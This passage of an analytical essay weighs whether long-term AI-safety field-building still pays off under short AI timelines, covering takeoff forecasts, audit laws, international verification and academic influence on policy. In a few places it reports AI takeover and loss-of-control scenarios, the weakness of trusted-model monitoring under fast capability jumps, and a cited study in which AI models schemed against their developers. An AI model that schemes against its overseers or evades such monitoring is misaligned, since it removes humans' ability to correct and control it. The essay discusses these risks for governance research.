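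Adding more experts can't fix every weakness. Carlsmith observes that people disagree about which existing alignment research is good, so a bigger panel might argue for longer without agreeing. Bowkis and colleagues think that selecting and training judges carefully, giving them better tools and organising their deliberations would help, but probably not enough for the hardest judgements. They want researchers to develop better checking methods and test them on questions that experts can answer and non-experts can't. If non-experts with AI help reach the right answers, a company could manage with fewer specialists. These trials need some experts now to supply the answers, but they could produce results within a year or two, long before a new doctoral programme has its first graduates.

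A supply of qualified people also doesn't guarantee that companies will use them. The software company had more developers reviewing code by the end, but it also let far more code through without human review. An AI developer racing its competitors has the same incentive to skip expert review, and a stronger one if they skip it too. In that case, training another hundred checkers would change little unless the company had to wait for their verdict.

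## How long could human work matter after the first transformative systems?

People can direct AI researchers and check their results only while they still have some say over what AI does. The formula V × [S + (1 − S) × r] doesn't show how long that will last, because it treats the arrival of transformative AI as a single moment, when it is more likely to happen in stages. AI that can replace a good researcher may come first, followed months or years later by AI that beats top experts at nearly everything, and later still by superintelligence. The later period runs from the first transformative systems until human work stops making a difference. The longer it lasts, the higher r can be.

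Suppose transformative AI arrives in two years and a doctoral programme's first graduates finish in five, three years after the AI arrives. If the later period lasts one year, the graduates come too late, and only what the programme produced along the way counts, such as students' early papers. Then r might be 0.05. If the later period lasts ten years, the graduates have seven useful years left. If they would otherwise have had ten, and working beside capable AI halves the value of each year, r is 0.7 × 0.5, or 0.35. These figures are invented, but they show that extra time doesn't always help. A later period of three years would be little better than one of a single year, because it would end just as the first graduates finished.

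### A decade or two before superintelligence

David Manheim thinks the later period could, on an optimistic view, last a decade or even two. He was defending mathematical safety research, including agent foundations, soon after OpenAI announced its plan in 2023 to solve superintelligence alignment. Eliezer Yudkowsky, once the leading advocate of such research, had said too little time was left for it to have much effect. Manheim called that conclusion premature.

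Manheim borrows a premise from people who doubt that AI is dangerous. They often say that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, is speculative. If they are right, the first human-level systems won't quickly become superintelligent, and people will live alongside them for years while AI takes a growing share of the economy. Manheim thinks new policies, limited deployment and human supervision could probably keep those systems in check for a time, and that even pessimists should accept this.

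He doesn't expect those measures to work on superintelligence. A supervisor can review the work of an AI about as capable as she is, but not the work of one whose plans she doesn't understand. Aligning the first systems would therefore give researchers more time without solving the problem of aligning superintelligence, and theory that people start developing now might be ready by the time superintelligence arrives.

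All of this depends on the borrowed premise, and Manheim offers no evidence that the gap will be long. AI may also take over the mathematics well before the gap closes. When a reader asked whether language models would speed up this kind of theory, Manheim agreed that general AI could help, but didn't expect it to help mathematical safety work more than it helped efforts to make AI more capable. OpenAI's 722 manuscripts suggest that AI may take over the proofs first, which would leave theorists with the definitions and the choice of problems.

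Manheim also addressed whether mathematical work would take resources from urgent work. He thought safety research on language models was not badly short of money, and that some people who could do the mathematics were less suited to programming neural networks. For those mathematicians, even a modest chance of a long gap could be reason enough to continue.

### What a lead of a few months could buy

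Even a short later period could contain a lot of research if AI does it. Lukas Finnveden estimated how much, using figures for the world's AI chips in early 2023. In his simplified scenario, a cautious group of companies or countries is some months ahead of its rivals. It develops AI as fast as they do until the next step would carry a serious risk of AI takeover. Then it stops making its systems more capable and uses them only for alignment research until the rivals catch up.

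He converts months of lead into research in three steps:

- Training a very large model occupies a quarter of the world's AI chips for a year. The same chips can then run enough copies of it to write about 20 million tokens (fragments of words) a second.
- He guesses that 100 tokens advance alignment as much as one second of a human researcher's time, and that ten streams of text can share the job, with ten tokens each.
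- Each stream produces about 50 tokens a second, so an AI researcher thinks five times as fast as a person. It also works 24 hours a day instead of eight, so it does 15 months of work in one.

Finnveden concludes that each month of lead is worth 15,000 researchers working for 15 months. His assumptions multiply to about 40,000 researchers, but he says he more or less made up one of them, the figure of 100 tokens, which could be wrong by a much larger factor. With a thousand times the computing power and a shorter training run, he gets 1.5 million researchers.

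That larger number no longer looks far-fetched. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that once AI reaches expert level at today's running costs, one leading developer's current computing power could run the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers. They also cite a May 2026 estimate that open models, which anyone can download, trail the best closed ones by four months. On Finnveden's assumptions, a four-month lead would give every AI researcher five years.

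Human supervisors would still have only four months. Finnveden warns that if alignment methods depend on human supervision, the number of supervisors and how fast they think could drastically limit what the AI researchers achieve. An expert ready on the first day would be extremely valuable, but a student who needs two more years would miss the whole period. The lead could also disappear overnight if a rival stole the model.

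The plan also fails if the leading group won't stop. Finnveden suggests that how well people eventually understand alignment may depend less on the research they did in advance than on whether the key actors are willing and able to slow down near the end. That ability might depend on precedents and agreements made years earlier. So on his account, slow work on institutions could keep more of its value than slow technical work, even if the later period is very short.

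### Is AI progress already feeding on itself?

The length of the later period depends largely on how strongly better AI speeds up the next improvement in AI. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, call an acceleration self-sustaining if progress would keep speeding up without any growth in human staff or computing power. They test for it by multiplying three numbers:

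- how much algorithms improve when research effort rises by 1%
- how much effective research effort rises when AI becomes 1% more capable
- how much more capable AI becomes when algorithms improve by 1%

If the product is above one, each round of improvement comes faster than the last. If it is below one, progress slows unless companies keep adding people and chips.

On their calibration, the acceleration becomes self-sustaining if a one-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines benchmark results, makes AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate that the gain has been about 9% since coding agents appeared, based on the speedups that engineers report. They therefore think the acceleration is not yet self-sustaining, though the gain has been growing. Two of them cautioned in a note for METR (2026) that the calibration is "very loose" and that they can't rule out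 a long and rapid acceleration.

METR's later review of Anthropic points towards a stronger effect than that calculation. Lifland and colleagues say the review puts the speedup from AI five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, although METR would not have been surprised by an overall pace anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. Even a large speedup can be a one-time increase. Whether it sustains itself depends on how much each new model adds to the speedup, which one measurement can't show.

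Cunningham and colleagues also describe "growth spurts" that fade. Suppose training a model has two stages that each use half of the computing power, and AI can improve only the second. Making that stage ten times more efficient cuts the total computing power needed by 45%, but another tenfold gain cuts what remains by only about 8%. AI might also become superb at tasks that can be scored quickly, such as making programs run faster, while improving less at work whose results are hard to check. Human experts would then stay useful for longer in the conceptual work that Carlsmith worries about.

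### Two readings of the next few years

Chan and colleagues take the possibility of a fast takeoff more seriously. According to Stan (2026), in *The window for action may close*, the paper's 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark, all writing in a personal capacity. They report that "tentative extrapolations" of recent trends have AI completing months-long AI research projects by mid-2028, and say full automation within the next few years deserves to be taken seriously.

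Their estimate of what happens next relies on historical data from three areas of AI research, which suggest that growth in the automated workforce would more than offset the rising difficulty of finding new ideas. If that held and nothing else got in the way, progress would be ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation, and AI would then make a year's worth of today's progress in about five weeks. Those first eighteen months would contain roughly four to six years of progress at today's pace, depending on the shape of the curve. A student who began a doctorate at full automation would find her field transformed before the end of her second year.

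Several things could prevent or slow an explosion in AI progress. Experiments need computing power, and nobody knows whether they will need more of it as models grow. Internet text is growing too slowly to support even the current pace after 2028, though models can learn from their own attempts where a computer can check the answers. Training runs can take three months or more. Chan and colleagues agree with the economists that the gains have not reached the threshold for an explosion, but this is weak confirmation because they cite an earlier version of the economists' paper.

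In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) shows that growth approaching infinity at a fixed date is harder to achieve than recent economic models imply. The time AI needs to complete one round of the feedback loop, called the generation time, would have to shrink rapidly towards zero. If every generation needed a three-month training run, there could be at most four generations a year, however good the AI researchers were. Developers may get around this limit by repeatedly improving one model after its main training. Ord also identifies growth that is faster than exponential but never approaches infinity at a fixed date, so ruling out the most extreme case does not guarantee a long period in which human work still matters.

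Naam is more sceptical than any of these forecasters, and his data on everyday work at OpenAI and Google contradict the fast forecasts. Chan and colleagues partly agree with him. They note that benchmark gains sometimes fail to make people more productive, and that GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's debugging problems that experienced researchers can solve in hours or days. If Naam is right, companies could announce an automated researcher and then spend years turning it into one that needs little help. Human work would keep much of its value during those years.

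The evidence is consistent with human work mattering for anywhere from about a year to well over a decade after the first transformative systems. A long period has become harder to defend since METR reported on Anthropic, but there are no published measurements of how fast AI improves after full automation, because no company has reached it.

### Why early arrival probably goes with a fast takeoff

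Forethought gives two reasons to think that the sooner transformative AI arrives, the shorter the period after it will be, so a planner can't use one average length for every arrival date. First, improvements in software, chip design and chip production can each drive an intelligence explosion, and the fastest of these feedback loops will probably be automated first. An early explosion would therefore run mostly on software, which developers can improve and reuse almost at once, while a later one would depend more on factories. Second, the harder each gain in intelligence is to achieve, the longer AI takes both to reach human level and to move past it.

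The date forecasts include some of this link. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) predicts the dates of both the full automation of coding and superintelligence, so an assumption that brings the first date forward will often bring the second forward too.

The table applies the two values of r from the doctoral programme to a five-year project. The survival probability of 0.20 is the earlier rough guess for the AI Futures Project's November forecast.

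| Forecast | S | Share of value kept if r = 0.05 (short later period) | Share kept if r = 0.35 (long later period) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord's, 1 in 5 within five years | 0.80 | 81% | 87% |
| Median four years away | 0.45 | 48% | 64% |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | 0.20 | 24% | 48% |

On the AI Futures Project's forecast, a long later period would double the slow project's value, so the project would have to be about twice as good as urgent work to be worth choosing, instead of about four times as good. On Ord's forecast, the difference is six percentage points. The forecasters who most need a long later period to justify slow work therefore have the least reason to expect one.

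The value of r matters only if AI arrives before the project pays off, so averaging r over all scenarios can mislead. Suppose the forecaster in the second row expects r to be 0.05 if AI arrives early and 0.35 if it arrives late. Her average is about 0.19, which would mean the project keeps 55% of its value. But AI arrives before the project pays off only in the early scenarios, so the right figure is 0.05, and the project keeps 48%.

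Human work could still matter for years after the first transformative systems. If the acceleration stayed narrow, as Cunningham and colleagues think possible, an automated AI researcher could arrive early, years before AI beat people at everything else. Governments could also lengthen that period on purpose. In *AI 2040*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published as a recommendation and not a prediction, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes the plan as a verified slowdown in which companies in several countries scale up over perhaps a decade instead of a single year.

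Someone who gives such a deal a one-in-five chance, and otherwise expects a short later period, should set r at about 0.11 (0.2 × 0.35 + 0.8 × 0.05). On the AI Futures Project's forecast, the project would then keep 29% of its value, up from 24%. The gain is modest because the deal is assumed to be unlikely. It also depends on urgent work, because someone has to secure the slowdown before slow work can benefit from it.

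### What a takeover or a seizure of power would do

An AI takeover would reduce r to about zero, since systems in control would have no reason to consult human experts. It would also destroy most of the value of projects that finished in time, unless they had helped to prevent it. The formula leaves this out, so both of its terms need a discount for the chance of takeover. The discount is probably largest in the early scenarios. Forethought points out that many defences use weaker, trusted models to restrain stronger ones, and that such defences work less well when capabilities jump quickly.

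Paul Christiano had long believed that AI would take off relatively gradually, but in September he warned of a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control", Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) reports. By November, according to Zvi, he was predicting that AI could take over within six to twelve months and calling for a pause. If he is right about the speed, a project that starts now and needs five years has almost no residual value without that pause.

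A permanent concentration of power would affect some safety projects more than others. Chan and colleagues argue that today's checks on power, between countries, between firms and within governments, would fail if one party became far cleverer and more effective than everyone else. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a summary of the same paper, adds that an intelligence explosion could turn a modest lead into a decisive one. The winners would still want their AI to obey them, so they might employ alignment researchers, whose work would serve whatever the winners wanted. Independent auditors and scholars of international law would have nobody left to persuade, and r for training more of them would be near zero while the arrangement lasted.

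Human work could also lose its influence without a seizure of power. In December, Zvi's *AI #197* described a growing debate about what people should do if they built an aligned superintelligence. Many participants, including Zvi, opposed handing the future over to AI, but he thought the pressure to do so would be very strong and that, once such a system exists, the known alternatives look worse in one way or another. If people did hand over control, the period in which human work matters would end then, however well the AI treated them.

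## What safety and governance work would continue after the first transformative systems?

Even if the period after the first transformative systems is long, it strengthens the case for slow projects only if people still have work to do in it. Likely work includes testing each new generation of AI, auditing the companies that build it, investigating accidents, enforcing international agreements, stopping small groups from seizing power, and making decisions that need the public's consent. Whether people would keep doing these jobs depends on why they do them now.

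### Skill and authority

Some tasks, such as searching a new model for dangerous abilities, need people only for their skill. AI will probably take over these tasks once it does them better or more cheaply. Other tasks need human authority, because the result counts only if it comes from a person or body that others recognise as entitled to decide. An experienced detective may judge a defendant's guilt more accurately than a jury does, but she has no authority to convict.

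One way to tell the two apart is to ask what would still be missing if an AI did the task flawlessly. Nothing would be missing from a correct report that a model could help someone make a weapon. But if the AI then decided that a country should accept that danger in return for faster medical research, the decision would lack the consent of the people who would live with the danger.

Most jobs combine skill and authority, but a few people usually hold most of the authority. A company's decision to release a model might depend on tests by 200 employees and a vote by seven directors. If AI does the testing, the 200 employees may lose their jobs while the directors keep theirs. A minister who can't follow an AI's reasoning and signs whatever it recommends still has formal authority but decides very little. Officials could also lose that formal authority if a legislature trusted AI more than them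 and gave it the power to decide.

### Testing, auditing and investigating AI companies

Someone has to repeat safety tests each time a developer trains a new model or connects an old one to new tools, so faster progress would create more of this work. Anthropic finished training three of its internal models between July and October 2026, and an auditor who visited every January would not have seen any of them until months later.

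New York's RAISE Act requires some safety reporting from 1 January 2027. It covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and places the heaviest duties on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. According to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, these large developers must publish a safety framework, review it at least once a year, and regularly send the state summaries of catastrophic risks from models they use internally. Current guidance sets quarterly deadlines for the summaries. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, or 24 hours in some cases.

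The state has created an office to read and judge these reports, and fees on developers will pay for it, according to the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*. The office was still small in September, when Spangler (2026) reported on it in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*. In November the attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit, and the governor launched a research centre at Binghamton University. CBS News' *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research* reports that 80 researchers there will test AI systems independently, and The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* adds that the centre will help the new office review companies' safety frameworks.

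The centre is the clearest sign of demand for trained people, but it will draw on academics who already have the expertise, so it is better evidence for the value of past training than for new doctoral places. Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* points out that the centre's staff can study only what companies disclose publicly, which leaves out unreleased models.

Illinois's SB 315 adds a requirement that large developers undergo an independent audit of their safety practices every year (Edinger, *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*, 2026). The governor has since signed the law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, with audits starting in 2028. The European Union's AI Act instead mostly regulates the makers and users of AI for sensitive purposes such as hiring. The EU has postponed their "high-risk" duties to December 2027 and August 2028. These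 duties will create work for people who assess and supervise such systems, but little of it will concern catastrophic risk.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI companies signed on 29 September 2026, also calls for outside auditors. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes four layers:

- internal controls that monitor models during training and use
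- an internal team that checks the controls and fixes problems
- an independent external auditor
- an independent committee of the board of directors, which receives the reports

The Accord is voluntary and suggests only that turning its commitments into law may make sense "over time". CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that on 3 December the signatories committed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and will aim to have their board committees meet by 31 January 2027.

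Nobody has settled who counts as an auditor under the Accord. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, notes that two companies could keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour, for example if one hired a firm that had helped design the controls it was assessing. Desai runs a company that sells AI assessments and would benefit from stricter standards, but the problem is real. The signatories also plan to meet regularly to set standards, so the companies being audited may influence what an audit covers.

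California has begun to fill this gap. From 2029, anyone who sells an audit of compliance with the state's AI laws will have to register. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* reports that auditors may not evaluate their own earlier work or assign anyone who was responsible for the work being audited at the company within the past 12 months. Audits are voluntary, but having one can reduce a developer's legal liability. Nine days after Governor Gavin Newsom signed the laws in September, he moved some of the deadlines forward by about a year.

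### How much demand do these duties create?

Demand for auditors who specialise in the most advanced models is probably in the hundreds. If fifteen developers each needed ten of these auditors for three months a year, that would amount to about 38 full-time jobs, or 150 if frequent new models required the auditors all year. Companies already employ many people with the right knowledge, so a large new training programme could easily produce more auditors than these laws require.

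Independence rules strengthen the case for training because they exclude some of the people who know a developer's systems best. Desai also argues that an audit needs the expertise of both technical evaluators, who understand how models behave and how attackers might misuse them, and assurance professionals, who know how to test controls and weigh evidence. Teaching an experienced auditor about AI, or an AI researcher about auditing, should take far less time than a doctorate, which matters to anyone who expects transformative AI before Illinois's first audits in 2028.

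Some of the demand may also disappear. AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* summarises a proposal to override state AI laws, which had not been enacted by July. In November, CBS News' *Illinois Gov. JB Pritzker calls for federal AI regulations* reported that the country still had no comprehensive federal rules. Pritzker wants the new Democratic Congress to pass rules that preserve the states' work. Congress is also considering the FRONTIER Act, which includes independent evaluation. A federal law could end the state duties or extend similar ones to the whole country.

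AI will probably do much of the auditing, since it is well suited to reading records and repeating tests. People would still be useful because an audit is meant to reassure outsiders. Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote one of California's two laws, said that industry can't simply "grade its own homework", according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. That objection would apply equally to a flawless AI auditor built and controlled by the developer. An outside firm could run its own AI auditors and take responsibility for the result under its own name and licence, but it might need only one human partner for work that now takes twenty staff.

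In incident investigations, too, AI could reconstruct what happened from millions of records faster than any team of people, but someone still needs the legal power to demand those records and decide who was at fault. METR's investigators at Anthropic were skilled, but they could not stop the company from redacting most of their best evidence. Investigators also depend on employees who are willing to talk, and Fox 32 Chicago's *New Illinois laws in 2027* reports that SB 315 protects people who raise safety concerns.

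### Running an international agreement

An agreement between rival governments would need more trained people than company audits do. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt the development of superintelligence, possibly for decades. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which considers extinction the likely result of building superintelligence with anything like current methods. The coalition would have to build the capacity to:

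- find existing AI chips, using sales records, electricity use, tips from whistleblowers and surprise inspections
- track new chips from the factories that make them
- inspect any site with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025
- ban training runs above 10^24 operations, and approve and monitor those between 10^22 and 10^24
- enforce limits on research that could lead to superintelligence, partly by interviewing researchers

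Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the banned research, which makes the interviews feasible. Inspectors would at first need continuous physical access to the chips. Scher and colleagues want engineers to develop tamper-resistant monitoring devices so that fewer inspections are needed.

Technology might therefore replace many inspectors, but each side would have to trust it. China has little reason to trust an American AI's finding that there is no secret data centre in Nevada, however accurate the AI is. A government trusts a human inspector's report partly because it sent her. For this reason, the proposal supports separate verification by each country. The two governments could build a verification system together, but their negotiators and engineers would need to understand both the technology and the other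 side's suspicions.

The proposal by Scher and colleagues fits the later period badly in one respect, because they want the halt to begin before anyone trains AI that can automate AI research. If such a system already existed, limiting new training would not be enough, because its owner could do harm by running it. Governments would also have to control the use of existing models, which Scher and colleagues say would require more invasive measures. An agreement made after transformative AI would probably need more inspectors than their plan does, working under rules that nobody has yet written.

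Some of the powers Scher and colleagues propose are dangerous. A state that tracks chips and interviews researchers could use those powers against its critics. They accept this risk because they think a race to superintelligence is more likely to end in authoritarian rule, and they suggest multilateral control, narrow mandates and transparency as safeguards. Those safeguards would also need staff, including lawyers and officials willing to refuse improper requests.

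Long-term field-building also matters for ending the halt. The conditions Scher and colleagues suggest for lifting it include a strong alignment research field that has been solving problems for years. They doubt that companies could safely shorten the wait by automating alignment research. If governments required such a record, nobody could meet the requirement by hiring at the last moment, but a research group founded in 2027 could have a record by the mid-2030s.

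### Decisions that need consent

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that preparing for advanced AI involves much more than alignment. They expect AI to speed up research enough to compress roughly a century of technological progress into a few years. During that time, people would face a rapid series of hard-to-reverse decisions, which MacAskill and Moorhouse call grand challenges. These include new weapons of mass destruction, autocracies that rely on AI, a race for resources in space, and the treatment of digital beings that may deserve moral consideration.

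MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that people can leave some of these problems to later systems, since well-aligned AI could handle them better than people can prepare for them now. But others will arrive before AI is able to help, and some will be easier to prevent early. For instance, countries may find it easier to agree on how to share resources in space while none of them knows who will be ahead. MacAskill and Moorhouse's agenda for today therefore includes preventing extreme concentration of power, giving responsible people more influence, using AI to improve collective decisions, and starting to develop rules for digital beings and for space.

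Little of that agenda requires many specialists. A few lawyers and philosophers could draft options for governing digital beings, and AI could soon help them write hundreds more. Choosing one would still require authority, because reasonable people want different things and expertise can't settle which of them a country should want. Forethought suggests that extra warning time helps institutions most with dangers that nearly everyone would want to prevent, such as engineered pandemics, and less with threats to how people form their values. Early preparation may therefore be most useful where people disagree about what counts as a good outcome.

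*Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose their influence without any AI seizing power. Economies and governments have served human interests partly because they needed human workers, consumers, taxpayers and soldiers. A government funded by taxes on wages has a reason to keep its citizens productive and reasonably content, and that reason weakens if most of its revenue comes from AI instead. This can happen without anyone planning it, because each company that replaces a worker may be making a sensible choice. People who lose economic power then find it harder to win laws that would protect them.

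This weakens the idea that human authority will outlast human skill. If officials listen to citizens partly because they need them, citizens might keep the right to vote long after governments stop needing to care how they vote. Preventing a seizure of power has also often depended on soldiers and civil servants who could refuse to take part, and their refusal would mean little if AI could do their jobs.

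Kulveit and colleagues recommend measuring how much influence people still have, limiting the role of AI in some decisions, and strengthening democratic institutions. The measurements are a good example of slow work whose value could last. Economists and political scientists who start now would have several years of data from before AI displaced many workers, which nobody could collect later. But this helps only if disempowerment is gradual, because a rapid takeoff would leave no time to notice a trend.

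### Which of this work does field-building prepare people for?

Most of the field-building described so far, such as doctorates, research groups and student groups, teaches people to do research. That prepares them for the skilled part of each task, which is the part AI is most likely to take over.

| Work | What AI may take over | What may still need people | Preparation today |
|---|---|---|---|
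| Testing new models | Designing and running the tests | Deciding which results should stop a release | Strong on testing, weak on deciding |
| Auditing developers | Reading records and checking controls | Standing behind the verdict | Few people know both AI and auditing |
| Investigating incidents | Reconstructing events | Demanding evidence and assigning fault | Little that is specific to AI |
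| Verifying an agreement | Monitoring chips and spotting anomalies | Negotiating, and reassuring a rival government | A small research community |
| Limiting power and obtaining consent | Analysing and drafting options | Voting, judging and refusing orders | Trains advisers more than decision-makers |

The last column is a rough judgement, since no one has published a count of the people ready for each kind of work. If it is right, training programmes would keep more of their value by teaching safety researchers law, auditing or diplomacy, and by teaching AI to people who already hold office. Advisers would also remain somewhat useful, because officials who understand nothing about AI can't use their authority well.

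If a fifth of a five-year programme's value comes through roles that need human authority, and AI takes over everything else soon after it arrives, r is about 0.2. With S at 0.2, the rough figure for the AI Futures Project's November forecast, the programme keeps 36% of its value. If only a twentieth comes through those roles, it keeps 24%.

However, positions of authority usually take a long time to reach. Forethought thinks supporting candidates for state or junior national office is more valuable if transformative AI arrives in 2035 or 2045 than in 2027, because politicians need years to rise. Judges and senior diplomats do too. On short timelines, a funder who wants to influence these decisions would do better to inform the people who already hold such posts than to help a student reach one.

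### Rules written for slower AI

Today's rules may be too slow for the period after the first transformative systems. If AI progress became ten times faster after full automation, as Chan and colleagues think possible, an annual audit would cover ten years of progress at today's pace, and a company that took 72 hours to report an incident would be reporting it after a month's worth. Human auditors could not keep up by working harder, so regulators would have to either let AI do most of the monitoring or make companies slow down.

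The definitions would also become outdated. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to train a model to a given level of ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, matching a model that once took 10^26 operations would take about 1.2 × 10^24 four years later, far below New York's threshold. The same trend would make the coalition's limit on unmonitored chips ineffective, which is one reason Scher and colleagues want to restrict research as well as computing power.

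Regulators can revise a threshold more easily than they can found an agency. New York's office can issue rules, and Newsom's order shows how quickly a government can accelerate an existing scheme. But the order could not create auditors, and anyone who qualifies in time for the new deadlines will probably have started with most of the necessary skills.

None of this work helps if a takeover, or a jump to superintelligence within weeks, leaves no later period in which to do it. Even then, offices and auditors already at work could make a difference in the months just before transformative AI arrives.

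## Does academic standing give safety researchers influence on policy?

Lawmakers need advice on which AI risks are serious and which safeguards might work. One argument for slow field-building is that officials listen to people with academic standing. After a researcher has published for years and won a university post, governments put her on expert panels and invite her to testify, and lawmakers turn her evidence into rules. If this is right, professorships in AI safety are worth funding.

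Building academic standing is by far the slowest step. A researcher may publish for ten years after a doctorate before a government asks them to lead a panel. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) describes how the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, picks its authors. Governments and organisations nominate experts and submit their CVs and relevant publications. A bureau then chooses among them by expertise, while balancing regions, genders, institutions and disciplines. A newcomer with two papers would struggle to be selected.

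Once officials have chosen their experts, the experts' advice can shape legislation quickly. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, asked for expert advice on AI in September 2024. He received a draft report six months later, and within a year of his request the legislature had passed a bill that drew on the final version.

### Who brings research to regulators?

People can also give officials evidence without being individually asked. Before a US federal agency issues a rule, it generally has to publish a proposal and consider written comments, which anyone may submit. In November, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, measured what evidence people supply in these comments.

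They collected 13,698 comments on AI from 40 dockets, the files in which an agency gathers responses to one proposal or question. After removing short comments, near-duplicates from mass campaigns and files with little usable text, they had 2,664 left. A language model extracted the citations. In a test on hand-labelled comments, it found about 90% of the sentences that cited something, and about 82% of the sentences it picked out did cite something. The table compares other commenters with businesses, for comments of equal length.

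| Commenter | Citations of all kinds (business = 1) | Citations of research articles (business = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| University | 2.4 | about 8 |
| Government body | 2.2 | 5.6 |
| Civil society organisation | 2.3 | 3.4 |
| Trade association or coalition | 1.7 | 1.1 (no significant difference) |
| Individual | 0.6 | 0.6 |

University commenters were among the most likely to cite scientific literature, although the figure for government bodies is very uncertain. Businesses relied mostly on websites and cited research articles 83% less often. Tran and colleagues don't know what those websites contained, so the businesses' evidence may not have been worse. AI companies publish many of their safety tests on their own sites, and a regulator might learn more from one of those tests than from a journal article.

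Universities were biased too. About 40% of the research works they cited came from their own institutions, compared with about 15% for businesses. Of the 779 commenters in this part of the study, 38 accounted for 55% of all self-citations, and nine of the 38 were universities.

About 42% of the citations to research were to preprints, papers that had not yet passed peer review. A new result can therefore appear in a comment within weeks, whoever wrote it. The long first step matters much less for getting evidence cited than for getting a seat on a panel.

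None of this measures influence, because most of the dockets have not produced a regulation and Tran and colleagues could not test whether citations changed anything. They cite a study of 854 federal rules in which about two thirds of the agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Other research they review found that businesses have disproportionate influence on final rules. They add that the AI industry has an enormous advantage over other commenters in the media, in lobbying and in testimony to Congress. A company whose staff can meet officials in person has less need to put its evidence in a comment.

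### How an expert report fed into a California law

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, gave academics a formal role in advising him on AI policy. In September 2024 he vetoed SB 1047, a bill by Senator Scott Wiener that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest models. He objected that it covered models based on their size, regardless of their use, and wrote that any California approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science". He then asked three people to advise him: Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist; Jennifer Chayes, a dean at Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace.

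Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) wrote *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* with help from 20 other scholars. They published a draft in March 2025, received comments from 24 named reviewers and more than 60 public submissions, and finished the report on 17 June. They took no position on any bill, but recommended that the state protect whistleblowers and outside evaluators, collect reports of harm, and require companies to publish more about their safety practices.

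In September the legislature passed SB 53, Senator Scott Wiener's second attempt, and Newsom signed it at the end of the month. Wiener's office claimed in a press release, *What They Are Saying*, that the bill "enacts recommendations" of the working group, but acknowledged that the group had endorsed no legislation. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for legislators, *SB 53* (2025), first describes the bill as an attempt to implement the recommendations and later, more accurately, as incorporating "some" of them.

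| Subject | What the scholars advised | What SB 53 required by September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety practices | Developers should publish information about them | Large developers publish a safety framework and a report on each new model |
| Independent checking | Third-party evaluation, with legal protection for evaluators | Developers disclose how far third parties took part; an earlier version had required audits from 2030 |
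| Whistleblowers | Clear protections | Protection for employees who work on critical safety risks, but not for contractors |
| Incidents | Mandatory reports from developers and voluntary ones from users | Developers report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger; the public may also report |
| Who is covered | Avoid relying on company size, or on training compute alone, and be ready to change the measure | Developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, with heavier duties above $500 million in revenue; a state department recommends changes each year |

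When the bill departed from the advice, the reason was usually political. To satisfy opponents, lawmakers removed the audits, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and took away the attorney general's power to redefine who was covered. The state returned to independent auditing a year later, but only with a voluntary scheme.

Committee staff quoted the academics at length, with page numbers, on thresholds, incident reporting and the tobacco industry's concealment of its own research. This documents their contribution to the legislative record, but it is much harder to show that they caused any provision. SB 1047 already contained safety protocols, whistleblower protections, independent audits and a public computing cluster for researchers before Newsom asked anyone for advice. The committee lists SB 1047 and the European Union's AI Act among the bill's inspirations. Three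 advocacy groups sponsored the bill, which supports the rival view that campaigners achieve more than scholars.

The academics probably influenced Newsom more than anyone else. He had rejected one bill for lack of evidence, and the next one came with quotations from experts he had chosen, which made a second veto harder to justify. Nobody can know what he would have done with SB 53 if the working group had never met. But if this explanation is right, the group's standing gave it an influence that unknown researchers with good arguments could not have had.

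That standing came mostly from outside the AI safety field. None of the three leaders had built a reputation in AI safety, and safety specialists took part mainly as reviewers, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI. Anderljung's inclusion is a small success for long-term field-building, since he works in AI governance, the field Allan Dafoe set out to found.

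Committee staff also cited safety research that had no one's academic standing behind it. In their section on loss of control, they cited a preprint, then about nine months old, in which AI models schemed against their developers. They drew on companies' own test results too and, in a footnote on how soon general AI might arrive, cited *AI 2027*, which was self-published on a website.

### A report for thirty governments

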